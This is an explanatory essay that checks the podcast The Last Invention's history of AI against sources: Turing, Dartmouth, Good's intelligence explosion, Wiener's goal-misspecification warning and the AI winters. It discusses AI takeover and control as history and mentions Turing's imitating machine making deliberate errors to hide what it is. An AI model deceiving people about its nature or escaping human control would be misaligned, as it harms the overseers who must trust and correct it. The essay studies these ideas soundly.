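# How the podcast The Last Invention tells the history of AI, from Turing to deep learning

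## What history does The Last Invention tell, and who tells it?

Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast about where artificial intelligence (AI) came from and why the people closest to it disagree so sharply about where it leads. Longview, a media company founded by the audio journalists Andy Mills and Matthew Boll, released a trailer on 15 September 2025 and eight numbered episodes between 2 October and 20 November. The title comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people ever need to make. The episodes run to about seven hours in total. Two of them, "The Signal" and "Playing the Wrong Game", take up a quarter of that time and contain most of the early history, from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking to the neural networks of the 2010s.

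Gregory Warner hosts the series and asks most of the questions. He reported from East Africa for NPR, the American public radio network, and covered the economics of health care for the business programme *Marketplace*. Mills is the main reporter. Longview lists him as a co-creator of *The Daily*, the New York Times's news podcast, and as the maker of documentary series including *Rabbit Hole*, *Caliphate* and *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling*.

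Both men have explained what drew them to the subject. In Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (November 2025), Mills said debates are his favourite thing to cover because he wants to know why intelligent people reach "such different conclusions when looking at the same material". In Digital Disruption's *AI's Most Dangerous Truth* (January 2026), Warner said that news coverage at the time focused on deepfakes and lost jobs, while the larger questions about human survival "had haunted AI really from its beginning". He wanted to bring listeners into that older argument without simply frightening them. If Warner is right about its age, the shock of ChatGPT alone can't explain today's fear. Readers can check his claim against the papers of Turing, Good and the field's founders.

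### The order of the episodes

The first episode, "Ready or Not", describes the current dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly everything a human mind can. Episodes 2 and 3 cover the origins of the ambition to build one. The fourth, "Speedrun", runs from the laboratory DeepMind to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It follows the rivalry among Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who each feared what a competitor might build and set out to build it first. The fifth, "Contact", covers the months after the release, including Altman's testimony to the US Senate and the evening in February 2023 when a Microsoft chatbot wrote pages of romantic declarations to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The last three episodes are about people who want to stop ("The AI Doomers"), people who want to prepare ("The Scouts") and people who want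 to speed up ("The Accelerationists").

The Last Invention's *EP 1* (2025) begins as an investigation into a claim by Mike Brock, a former technology executive, who tells Mills that a faction in Silicon Valley is plotting to replace the US government with AI. Mills could not confirm some of Brock's claims, and others did not hold up. But through his calls he found that many industry leaders openly expect their machines to replace nearly every human worker and think this may be the best thing that ever happened to humanity. The makers promise in the closing preview to go back to where the technology began, so listeners learn what the dispute over AI is about before they hear about Turing.

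The two journalists tell this history with the present in view. The Last Invention's *EP 2* (2025) opens with news clips about ChatGPT, cuts to 1940 and the German submarines in the Atlantic, and returns at the end to ChatGPT, when the journalists agree that Turing's old story has come true. This makes seventy years easy to follow, but a history told towards a known ending tends to favour the events that led to it.

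Longview added five episodes to *The Last Invention* after the numbered eight. Mills interviewed the columnist Ezra Klein in December 2025 and the political strategist Steve Bannon in January 2026. The team then covered AI sceptics, a computer that runs on living human neurons, and, on 16 April 2026, the man charged with trying to kill Sam Altman. Between then and 24 September 2026, the feed added nothing more about AI, only the first part of a series on the Bible in July and three episodes on homelessness in September.

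### The dispute that the history has to explain

Roose explains AGI in the first episode of The Last Invention. Unlike a chess program, which does one thing, a general system could learn a new job, such as a lawyer's or a factory worker's, roughly as a clever person does. Roose says many people in the industry regard the brain as a kind of biological computer and see no reason why a machine could not match it. A decade earlier, engineers at the big technology companies would have laughed at a colleague who talked this way. By autumn 2025, most of the people Roose spoke to who were closest to the technology expected machines to outdo humans at almost all mental work within about three years.

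The next step is superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Connor Leahy, a computer scientist who campaigns against building one, defines it more strictly, as a system more competent at every task than all of humanity put together. His example is the semiconductor supply chain, which humanity can build but no single person could. A superintelligence in his sense could build it by itself. Mills connects the two ideas by arguing that a machine that can do any job can do the job of an AI researcher, so it can build a better machine, which can then do the same.

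People disagree about how to respond to this prospect. Mills told Digital Disruption that he found eight or nine ways of sorting them before he settled on the three camps he thought most influential.

- **Accelerationists** hold that AI should be developed faster. They expect cures for disease, cheap energy and general abundance, and regard the fears as overblown. Mills counts Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg among them.
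- **Doomers** hold that the current race may well end in human extinction and that governments should halt it. Leahy wants the law to forbid even the attempt to build a superintelligence. Many in this camp dislike the name, which one interviewee calls a pejorative that the accelerationists coined. Some prefer "realists", but Mills found that everybody in the dispute claims that word.
- **Scouts** share much of the doomers' fear but think that stopping is probably impossible, and perhaps undesirable given the benefits. They want governments, universities and the press to start preparing at once. Mills made up this name himself, after the Boy Scouts and their motto, "Be prepared". He tried it on the philosopher William MacAskill, who turned out to have been a scout for fifteen years.

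The division into three camps is useful, but some people don't fit it neatly. Altman is with the accelerationists in the first episode, and in the fourth he is one of those who "warned most loudly" about the danger. The accelerationist label fits his actions better than his statements. All three camps also assume that AGI is coming and will change everything. People who doubt this have no camp, so the main series presents the history as background to an argument among believers. Mills said he had left the doubters until later because they were not shaping the conversation closest to the technology, and he gave them an episode in February 2026, three months after the main series ended.

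### The words the history needs

Episode 2 of The Last Invention divides early AI research into two schools, which disagreed about what intelligence is. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the book *Empire of AI*, explains them through two facts about people. The first is that people know things. Symbolic AI, whose supporters the series calls "symbolists", starts from this fact and builds intelligence from written rules and stored knowledge. A symbolic program for diagnosing illness would hold a long list of rules taken from doctors, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and work through them. Programs that imitate a specialist in this way are called expert systems.

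Connectionism starts from the other fact, that people learn. It builds intelligence from networks of simple units that learn from data, so nobody has to write the rules down. The connectionist's diagnostic program would start with no medical knowledge and go through thousands of past cases, changing itself a little whenever it got one wrong. Mills compares the symbolists' goal to a human expert and the connectionists' goal to a baby.

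The connectionists' tool is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights, which makes it hard to understand. A programmer can read the rule that led an expert system to a diagnosis, but a neural network contains a great many numbers, none of which means much alone. This difficulty runs through the whole series. Longview describes the breakthrough in episode 3 as a bargain in which "incredible performance" came with a loss of understanding.

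An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. Mills uses the term for the slump after the high hopes of the 1960s, when the programs had failed to do what their makers promised and the money began to run out.

### How the story gets told, and by whom

The episodes are structured as a conversation in which Warner asks what a newcomer would ask, often offering a guess, and Mills confirms or complicates it. When Warner suggests in episode 2 that Turing had supplied a practical way to recognise an AI, Mills answers that he used to think so too, but that the matter is more complicated. Warner also wonders whether a machine that learns like a baby would be harder to predict than one that follows rules. Mills says yes, and that people would come to fear it for that reason. Interviews and many old recordings play between these exchanges.

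Some of that sound is valuable evidence. Episode 2 includes recordings of Good discussing his 1965 paper and of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, recalling years when the laboratories had more money than they needed. It also includes a 1960s CBS television film in which researchers predict thinking machines within their lifetimes. Other clips are harder to use. In Longview's published transcript of episode 5, most of the news recordings are labelled only "news archive", with no broadcaster or date. Mills also inserts joking paraphrases ("Sounds great") between Altman's recorded answers to the senators. Listeners can tell the voices apart, but anyone quoting from the unlabelled, machine-made transcript could easily attribute Mills's words to Altman.

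Episode 2 has seven guests, including Leahy and Hao. Max Tegmark teaches machine learning at MIT and is prominent in the debate over AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a founding text of that debate. Sam Harris, an author and podcaster, has warned about AI since at least 2016. Robin Hanson is an economist and former AI researcher. Justin Murphy, a social scientist and online commentator, argues that people who worry about AI took their ideas from fiction. Hao returns in episode 3 with two other writers on the industry, Keach Hagey and Jasmine Sun. The other guests in that episode are Liv Boeree, a poker player and game theorist, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who helped bring about the events it covers.

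Longview does not name any historian of computing among the guests of either episode. The show notes for episode 2 link to two books, Hao's and Bostrom's, but not to any of the papers by Turing or Good that the episode discusses.

This choice of speakers is a sensible way for a series about a current dispute to find out what the past means to the people involved. Hinton and Bengio can describe first-hand what it was like to work on neural networks when few colleagues believed in them, which no historian could do. Bostrom and Tegmark can explain why a lecture from 1951 matters to them now.

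It is a less reliable way to find out what happened. The twelve guests lean towards the doomers and scouts. Leahy returns in the episode on doomers, and Tegmark, Bostrom and Boeree in the one on scouts, but none of the twelve appears in the episode on accelerationists. Murphy is the only one who plainly argues the accelerationists' side in the history. The makers are not very distant from their guests either. Mills calls Harris the most impassioned scout he knows personally, and StationLM's *Longview* records that Harris released an episode of his own podcast titled "The Last Invention" on the day the series began. Mills told Digital Disruption that most of his personal circle were doomers when he started, and that he leaned towards the doomers or scouts himself in the spring of 2025. He said the accelerationists' case had since weakened this bias, but he was still most interested in the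 risk to human existence.

The effect is clearest where two guests interpret the same document differently. In episode 2, Tegmark says Turing devised his test, in which a judge converses in text and must tell a machine from a person, as a canary in the coal mine, so that later generations would know when the danger was close. Hanson thinks it was a rhetorical device to make the idea of a thinking machine precise enough that academics could not dismiss it as vague. Mills includes both views and adds that Turing was usually quite matter-of-fact about the future of machines. But he emphasizes the warning more, including in the episode's title, "The Signal", and a listener who wants to know which interpretation is right will have to read what Turing wrote.

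## What did Turing, the Dartmouth founders and I. J. Good say?

### Turing's game and Turing's warning

Tegmark's canary, in The Last Invention's *The Signal* (2025), combines Turing's expectation that machines would one day take control with his test. Both ideas have some basis in what Turing wrote or said, but that doesn't settle whether he ever connected them.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asks whether machines can think, but immediately replaces the question with a game because the answer would depend on how people use the words. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must work out which is which while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine plays against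 a man, which is closer to the test people know today.

The interrogator may ask about anything, and the machine may answer deceptively. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

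The best-known numbers in the paper are a forecast, though people often mistake them for the test's pass mark. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

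In the same paper, Turing mentions the danger only as an objection, which he dismisses. Some people, he writes, hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He does not think this argument is substantial enough to need refuting, and suggests that those who feel this way seek consolation in the transmigration of souls.

The line about taking control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk Turing gave in about 1951 on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, according to a later introduction to the text. Near the end, Turing supposes "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are possible. He says intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to keep up with them. The machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by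 talking to each other, so he concludes that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

The episode's quotation stops there, but Turing's sentence continues "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon". *Erewhon* is an 1872 satirical novel about a country whose people destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. He still makes the prediction in the full sentence, but it sounds less like a solemn warning.

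The talk never mentions the imitation game, and its one remark about tests fits Tegmark's reading poorly. Turing says that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would "hardly be considered an adequate proof", because the machine would give itself away by repeating the same mistakes. A machine that learned from experience would impress him much more.

Both ideas do appear in another BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which Turing gave on 15 May 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes his forecast that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a suitably programmed machine was typing the answers. Turing also warned that a thinking machine might think better than we do. Even if people could keep it subservient by switching off the power at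 strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

This is the best evidence for Tegmark, but it is not enough. Turing does not say that success in the game would show that the danger was near. He puts success about fifty years away and the danger up to a thousand, so success could come some nine centuries too early to be a useful warning.

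Hanson thinks Turing wanted to make the idea precise enough to discuss, which matches the opening of the 1950 paper almost word for word. It also fits what Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician and friend of Turing's, remembered. A later introduction to the paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, quotes Gandy's view that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take machine intelligence seriously. Turing read passages aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

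Hanson's reading needs qualifying because Turing made the question precise without claiming to define thought. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him from a January 1952 radio discussion: "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Turing also said there that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. His date for a five-minute game with average judges was much earlier.

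### The child machine

The episode credits the connectionists of 1956 with the idea of building something like a baby instead of an expert. Turing had published the idea six years earlier. He estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day and discarding none, might finish a program for the imitation game in fifty years, and he wanted a faster way. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

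The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then change it and try again, a process like evolution but faster. The machine would learn partly from reward signals, which would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely to. Turing had tried this on a small scale, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Because a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments would learn very slowly, he also wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language, and he considered building in a complete system of logical inference.

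The proposal therefore combines the learning that connectionists would want with the built-in logic that symbolists would want, and belongs to neither of the series' two schools. Turing also anticipated the loss of understanding that the series presents as the drawback of neural networks. He writes that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

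### Has the signal come?

Test results suggest that Turing's story came true later than the series says. The series dates it to ChatGPT in 2022. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-person game as a randomised, controlled experiment with hypotheses registered in advance. They note that people had detected older language models (neural networks trained to produce text) more than 90 per cent of the time in earlier three-person tests.

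*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a benchmark made from the pair's transcripts, describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 284 people to be interrogators or human witnesses for eight rounds each. In each round, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, then chose the one that seemed human.

Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the character, it won only 36 per cent. Meta's LLaMa 3.1, with the same instructions to play the character, won 56 per cent, which is statistically no different from chance. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own sentences back into questions, won 23 per cent, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no character to play and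 won 21 per cent.

GPT-4.5 in character won 73 per cent of its games, so interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. They were right 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA, which suggests that the forecast set a low standard. A perfect imitation would win half its games, so the interrogators must have noticed real differences between GPT-4.5 and the humans and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

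Other experiments give a mixed picture, partly because they used different games.

- In an earlier version with one witness at a time, interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games with its best instructions, according to *Who are you?* (2026). Real people managed 66 per cent.
- The same paper cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot.
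- *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, whose designers had expected the language and culture to expose the model. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few games, the judges may still have had a modest advantage that the test could not detect.
- In spoken conversation people do better. The human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Turing had excluded the voice from his game as irrelevant.

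In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), most of the reasons interrogators gave for deciding they were talking to a machine concerned its writing style or its social and emotional manner. Fewer concerned signs of intelligence in the usual sense. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) supports this with statistical models that could use linguistic features of the text to predict which witness an interrogator would choose. In Jones and Bergen's exit survey, neither frequent use of language models nor self-reported knowledge of them was consistently related to interrogators' accuracy.

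Passing the Turing test shows that a machine can impersonate an ordinary person in a short typed chat, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about fraud. It is weak evidence of intelligence, because instructions to play a character doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it anything new about the world. It is no evidence that a machine can run a laboratory, design a better machine or escape human control. People who think such machines are close need to support that claim with tests of those abilities.

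Mills himself offers a better interpretation in the episode when he says Turing was predicting how people would treat a machine that communicated like an intelligent person. This is close to Turing's forecast about the use of words, which ChatGPT does fit, though it came about two decades late.

### The summer at Dartmouth

Turing died in 1954. In The Last Invention's account, a group of American scientists then took up his dream. They raised money for a ten-week summer programme at Dartmouth College in 1956, and planned to build a prototype of a thinking machine and establish a field of study. They split "right away" into symbolists and connectionists over what intelligence is.

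The proposal for the summer, dated 31 August 1955, has more modest aims, though they are still ambitious. Four researchers wrote it: John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten men together for two months, and the foundation gave them $7,500. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer, but they did not promise a prototype.

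Their central conjecture was that every feature of intelligence, learning included, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". A symbolist could take such a description to mean the rules of thought, and a connectionist could take it to mean only the rules by which a network learns. The founders' list of topics fits either reading. It covers programming computers, the use of language, "neuron nets", the theory of how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness and creativity. Under neuron nets, they ask how to arrange hypothetical neurons to form concepts, and they name Minsky and Rochester among those already working on the problem.

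In the episode, Hao explains the field's name as marketing. She says McCarthy first tried "automata studies", found that it did not excite the governments and non-profits he hoped would pay, and looked for something more evocative. McCarthy gave a different account. In a televised debate in Britain in 1973, he agreed that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for the summer. But he traced his dissatisfaction with "automata studies" to a book of papers that he and Shannon had collected under that title because Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy. McCarthy was disappointed when most of the papers turned out to be about automata and not intelligence, so he decided to avoid any more "false flags" and name the goal openly. In a book review in the late 1980s, he added that he had also wanted to avoid cybernetics, the study of feedback and control,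 and not have to accept or argue with its founder, Norbert Wiener.

Hao is right that McCarthy introduced the new name while seeking money. But he complained that the old name had attracted the wrong papers, and he doesn't mention funders rejecting it in either account. He gave these accounts many years later and they flatter him, so they don't prove that he gave no thought to how the new name would sound, but they do show that "marketing" is too simple an explanation.

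The claim that the field split that summer is harder to defend. People remember Minsky as a champion of the symbolic approach, but he had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks and built a small learning machine out of vacuum tubes in 1951. Rochester was simulating networks of neurons on an IBM computer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a symbolic program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Frank Rosenblatt, who would soon become the best-known advocate of neural networks, did not take part.

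The participants also didn't spend the summer debating as two parties. McCarthy recalled fifty years later that people came at different times, stayed for different periods and mostly kept to the research they had brought with them. The difference in approach also predated the workshop. At a conference session on learning machines in Los Angeles in March 1955, the logician Walter Pitts remarked that some of the speakers were imitating the nervous system while Newell was imitating the mind, and that the two approaches would no doubt come to the same thing in the end. Dartmouth gave the field a name and introduced some of its leaders to each other. The rivalry between two camps developed over the following decade, and the series simplifies the history by placing it at the founding.

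### Good's last invention

In a short entry on their list, "Self-improvement", the Dartmouth founders wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that the idea deserved study. Turing had written in 1950 that a machine might soon help to make up its own programs. He had also compared minds to atomic piles, saying that an idea dies away in most minds but sets off more and more new ideas in a few, and he asked whether a machine could do what those few minds do. I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker and later advised on the film *2001*, developed such suggestions into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

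The argument takes only a few sentences.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
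5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are sound, since the definition nearly contains their conclusion. The fourth is weak, because a machine that can design a better machine starts a series of improvements, but the series leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too fast. If each new machine brought half the gain of the one before, all the later gains would never add up to more than the first. Good gives no reason to rule this out. He also compares the machine with any single person, although whole industries design computers. Leahy avoids this problem by comparing the machine with all of humanity, but such a machine would be much harder to build in the first place.

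Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would need a very large artificial neural net looks better today.

Good's 1965 paper begins by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He hardly argues for this. He suggests that such machines could give useful political and economic advice, and that they would need to because they would also cause problems, such as overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once robots did the work. During the Cold War, it was easy to understand the hope that something cleverer than a government might help. But Good's opening sentence is closer to the views of today's accelerationists than to those of the doomers who quote his argument for an intelligence explosion.

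The quotations listed with the transcript of The Last Invention's episode include Good's line about the last invention but omit his condition about docility. Mills plainly knows that Good's paper is about more than invention, however, because in episode 5 he traces the alignment problem "all the way back" to it. In Longview's transcript, he explains that problem as how to ensure that AIs want what we want and value what we value.

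This is fair about Good's influence but a little generous about what he wrote. Good saw that the benefits depend on control, and he stated that condition in the same sentence as the promise. But he asked for docility, which is not the same as shared values, and he did not say how to get it. His wording is also circular, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so it must cooperate before they know how to make it cooperate. Five years earlier, Wiener had also published a warning about machines pursuing the wrong purpose.

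Good seems to have changed his mind about human survival. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the journalist James Barrat reports an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing in the third person, recalled the opening sentence of his paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He had stopped believing that rival countries would wait until they knew how to keep the machine docile, though he had not found a flaw in the explosion argument. The evidence for this change is a single private note, and Barrat's book argues for the same conclusion.

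## Why did the early optimism fail, and what followed?

### The money after Sputnik

The founders of AI left Dartmouth with a name for their field but very little money. In The Last Invention, Mills dates the change in funding to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States responded by giving universities and laboratories large amounts of money.

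In 1958 the US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to avoid being surprised again by a rival's technology. The agency opened an office for computing research in 1962, and the next year it gave MIT about $2.2 million for Project MAC, which absorbed Minsky's AI group. It kept paying roughly $3 million a year into the 1970s. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran the office, preferred to fund able people and let them choose their own problems. This helped Minsky's laboratory, but for about ten years hardly anyone there had to show that the work was useful.

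Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the words around it to a stored pattern, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user typed that her mother took care of her, ELIZA could reply with a question about who else in her family took care of her, though it contained no information about what mothers or care are. It was a very small step towards a thinking machine, though Mills mentions it as a sign of how fast the field was moving.

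To convey the researchers' mood, the series uses CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, a television film broadcast on 26 October 1960, according to Slashdot's *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem* (2019). At least one researcher in the film was doubtful, although Mills says they were all confident. The presenter opens by remarking that "even the scientists argue that one", and the first scientist to speak refuses to agree that machines think until he sees one produce something genuinely new. Another then says he expects something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. He is identified in the transcript as "Scientist 2", but the line is usually credited to Claude Shannon, and MIT's *The Thinking Machine* (1961) lists Shannon among the people who appear.

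Others made bolder predictions. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Darrach (1970), reporting for *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said he had been misquoted.

One forecast from the period was accurate. Norbert Wiener reported in 1960 that his friends expected computers to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programmers could measure their progress. Nobody had a comparable measure for a machine that could do any job, and forecasts of such a machine were mostly guesses.

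### The race with the Soviet Union

Mills says a rumour spread through the Department of Defense that Soviet AI researchers were very close behind America's. He says the official communications sound much like today's talk about China, and adds that accelerationists think the United States should respond to China as it did to Sputnik.

American experts took Soviet research seriously. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who went to Moscow for a congress in 1960, concluded that it lagged behind the West, but not by much. He expected the Soviets to move ahead rapidly if their researchers got better access to computers. CIA analysts later wrote that Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential for managing an increasingly complex economy and society, and were giving the research substantial support. The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence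 Research in the USSR* dates the analysts' report to September 1964.

The same CIA analysts called AI a "far out" field that researchers had barely begun to explore. They thought that if AI improved economic and strategic planning, it would particularly suit a centralised state like the Soviet Union. They feared a better-run rival, which is very different from fearing that someone will build a superintelligence first.

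The Americans also had trouble telling how much AI research the Soviets were doing. Levien and Maron's *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (1964) introduced the subject to officials and soldiers who had noticed the intense Soviet interest in it. But Soviet "cybernetics" covered far more than thinking machines. As Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* explains, Stalin's government had suppressed the work of some geneticists and linguists, who later revived it under that name. Holland (1969) reported the first concrete evidence that Soviet engineers were designing computers to run programs written for IBM's System 360, as one would expect of a country trying to catch up.

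Self-respect was a motive alongside fear of the Soviets. Howard Campaigne of the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, read a paper, *Time Is* (1964), to a conference that September. In the text that Ptak (2011) reproduces, Campaigne argues that if a thinking machine can be built, it must be, as "a matter of self-respect", and compares building one to climbing Everest.

Mills is right that the argument for racing China is much the same as the argument for racing the Soviets, but the situation is different. In the 1960s neither side knew how to build the thing they were supposedly racing for, and the CIA had to judge Soviet progress from a distance. Chinese companies now release capable models that anyone can download and test, and the best of them are some months behind the best American ones. Having a real rival makes the fear of losing more reasonable, but it doesn't show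 that the winner could control what it had built.

### Did nobody think about the consequences?

Bostrom tells Mills that the pioneers expected human-level machines within a decade or so, yet seem to have spent no time on what would happen if they succeeded. He says it was as if imagining such a machine had exhausted their imagination, and they could not take the obvious next step to superintelligence. Hanson's more down-to-earth explanation is that Americans of the time worried less about safety in general (their cars had no seat belts), that the researchers were asking whether the thing was feasible, and that they had learned from the Second World War that the side with the better technology wins. The series then introduces Good as the one researcher who did express serious concerns.

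Wiener (1960) had published a fuller warning before Good did, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began with a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine can go beyond its designer's limits, and that people may not understand what it is doing until it has finished.

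He then asked what would happen if someone gave such a machine the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed to maximize output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A machine trained on war games could win on points while losing the country, if the rules of the game left out something people cared about. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". This is the alignment problem, and Wiener states it more exactly than Good did, since even a perfectly docile machine could ruin the bottle factory.

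Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He had not changed his mind by 1981, when he praised another of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed, in contrast to later ones such as the *Science* article.

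Samuel's reply rebuts the idea that machines will develop desires out of nowhere, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on that idea. His bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to. The harm comes from the subsidiary intentions that Samuel himself allows for, because a programmer who specifies a goal can't foresee every step a fast machine will derive from it.

The worry extended beyond specialists. Wiener's 1964 book on these themes, *God & Golem, Inc.*, won a National Book Award (The Marginalian, 2019). That October, Burck (1964) began the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man* with the old fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers, and wrote that the computer was making that fear more real.

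Weizenbaum developed a different worry from watching people use ELIZA. His secretary had seen him write the program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give a computer certain jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, even if it could do them, because it cannot understand or respect a human being. He feared that people would give machines unwarranted authority. That could happen without superintelligence, so his concern fits poorly into the series' three camps, which all argue about superintelligence.

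Bostrom's claim is therefore too strong for the field as a whole, though it describes many of the people building the programs. Even for them, his idea of an exhausted imagination fits poorly with Minsky as Darrach quotes him. Minsky goes straight on to say that the machine would educate itself to genius level in a few months and that soon afterwards "its powers will be incalculable", but he offers no plan for it.

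Military funding may explain this better than either guest does. Wiener, the best-known critic of learning machines, was outside the laboratories trying to build them because the military was paying for AI and he had publicly refused to do military research since 1947. McCarthy had also chosen the field's name partly to avoid him.

### Two winters

Mills says the AI winter came because the programs failed to deliver and because Washington eventually realised that the Soviet Union was not about to build a thinking machine. The second cause has less support, because the US government made its first big cut in 1966, in the middle of the Cold War, and the work it cut was on translating Russian.

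In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of them predicted that the general problem would be solved within three to five years. After a decade and about $20 million, the funding agencies asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess the results. ALPAC found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and that there was no shortage of human translators. American funding for machine translation then almost stopped.

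In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as a whole. In his 1973 report, he wrote that the field had nowhere had the impact its researchers had promised, and he gave a technical reason called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program must plan a series of actions and has ten options at each step. There are 100,000 possible plans of 5 steps and 10 to the power of 20 possible plans of 20 steps. A computer checking a million plans a second would finish the short problem in a tenth of a second and the long one in about three million years. Programs that did well on toy problems could therefore fail on real ones, and a faster computer would hardly help. Researchers needed ways to ignore nearly all the possibilities, but their existing methods worked only in narrow areas. After the report, the British government ended most of its support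 for AI outside a few universities.

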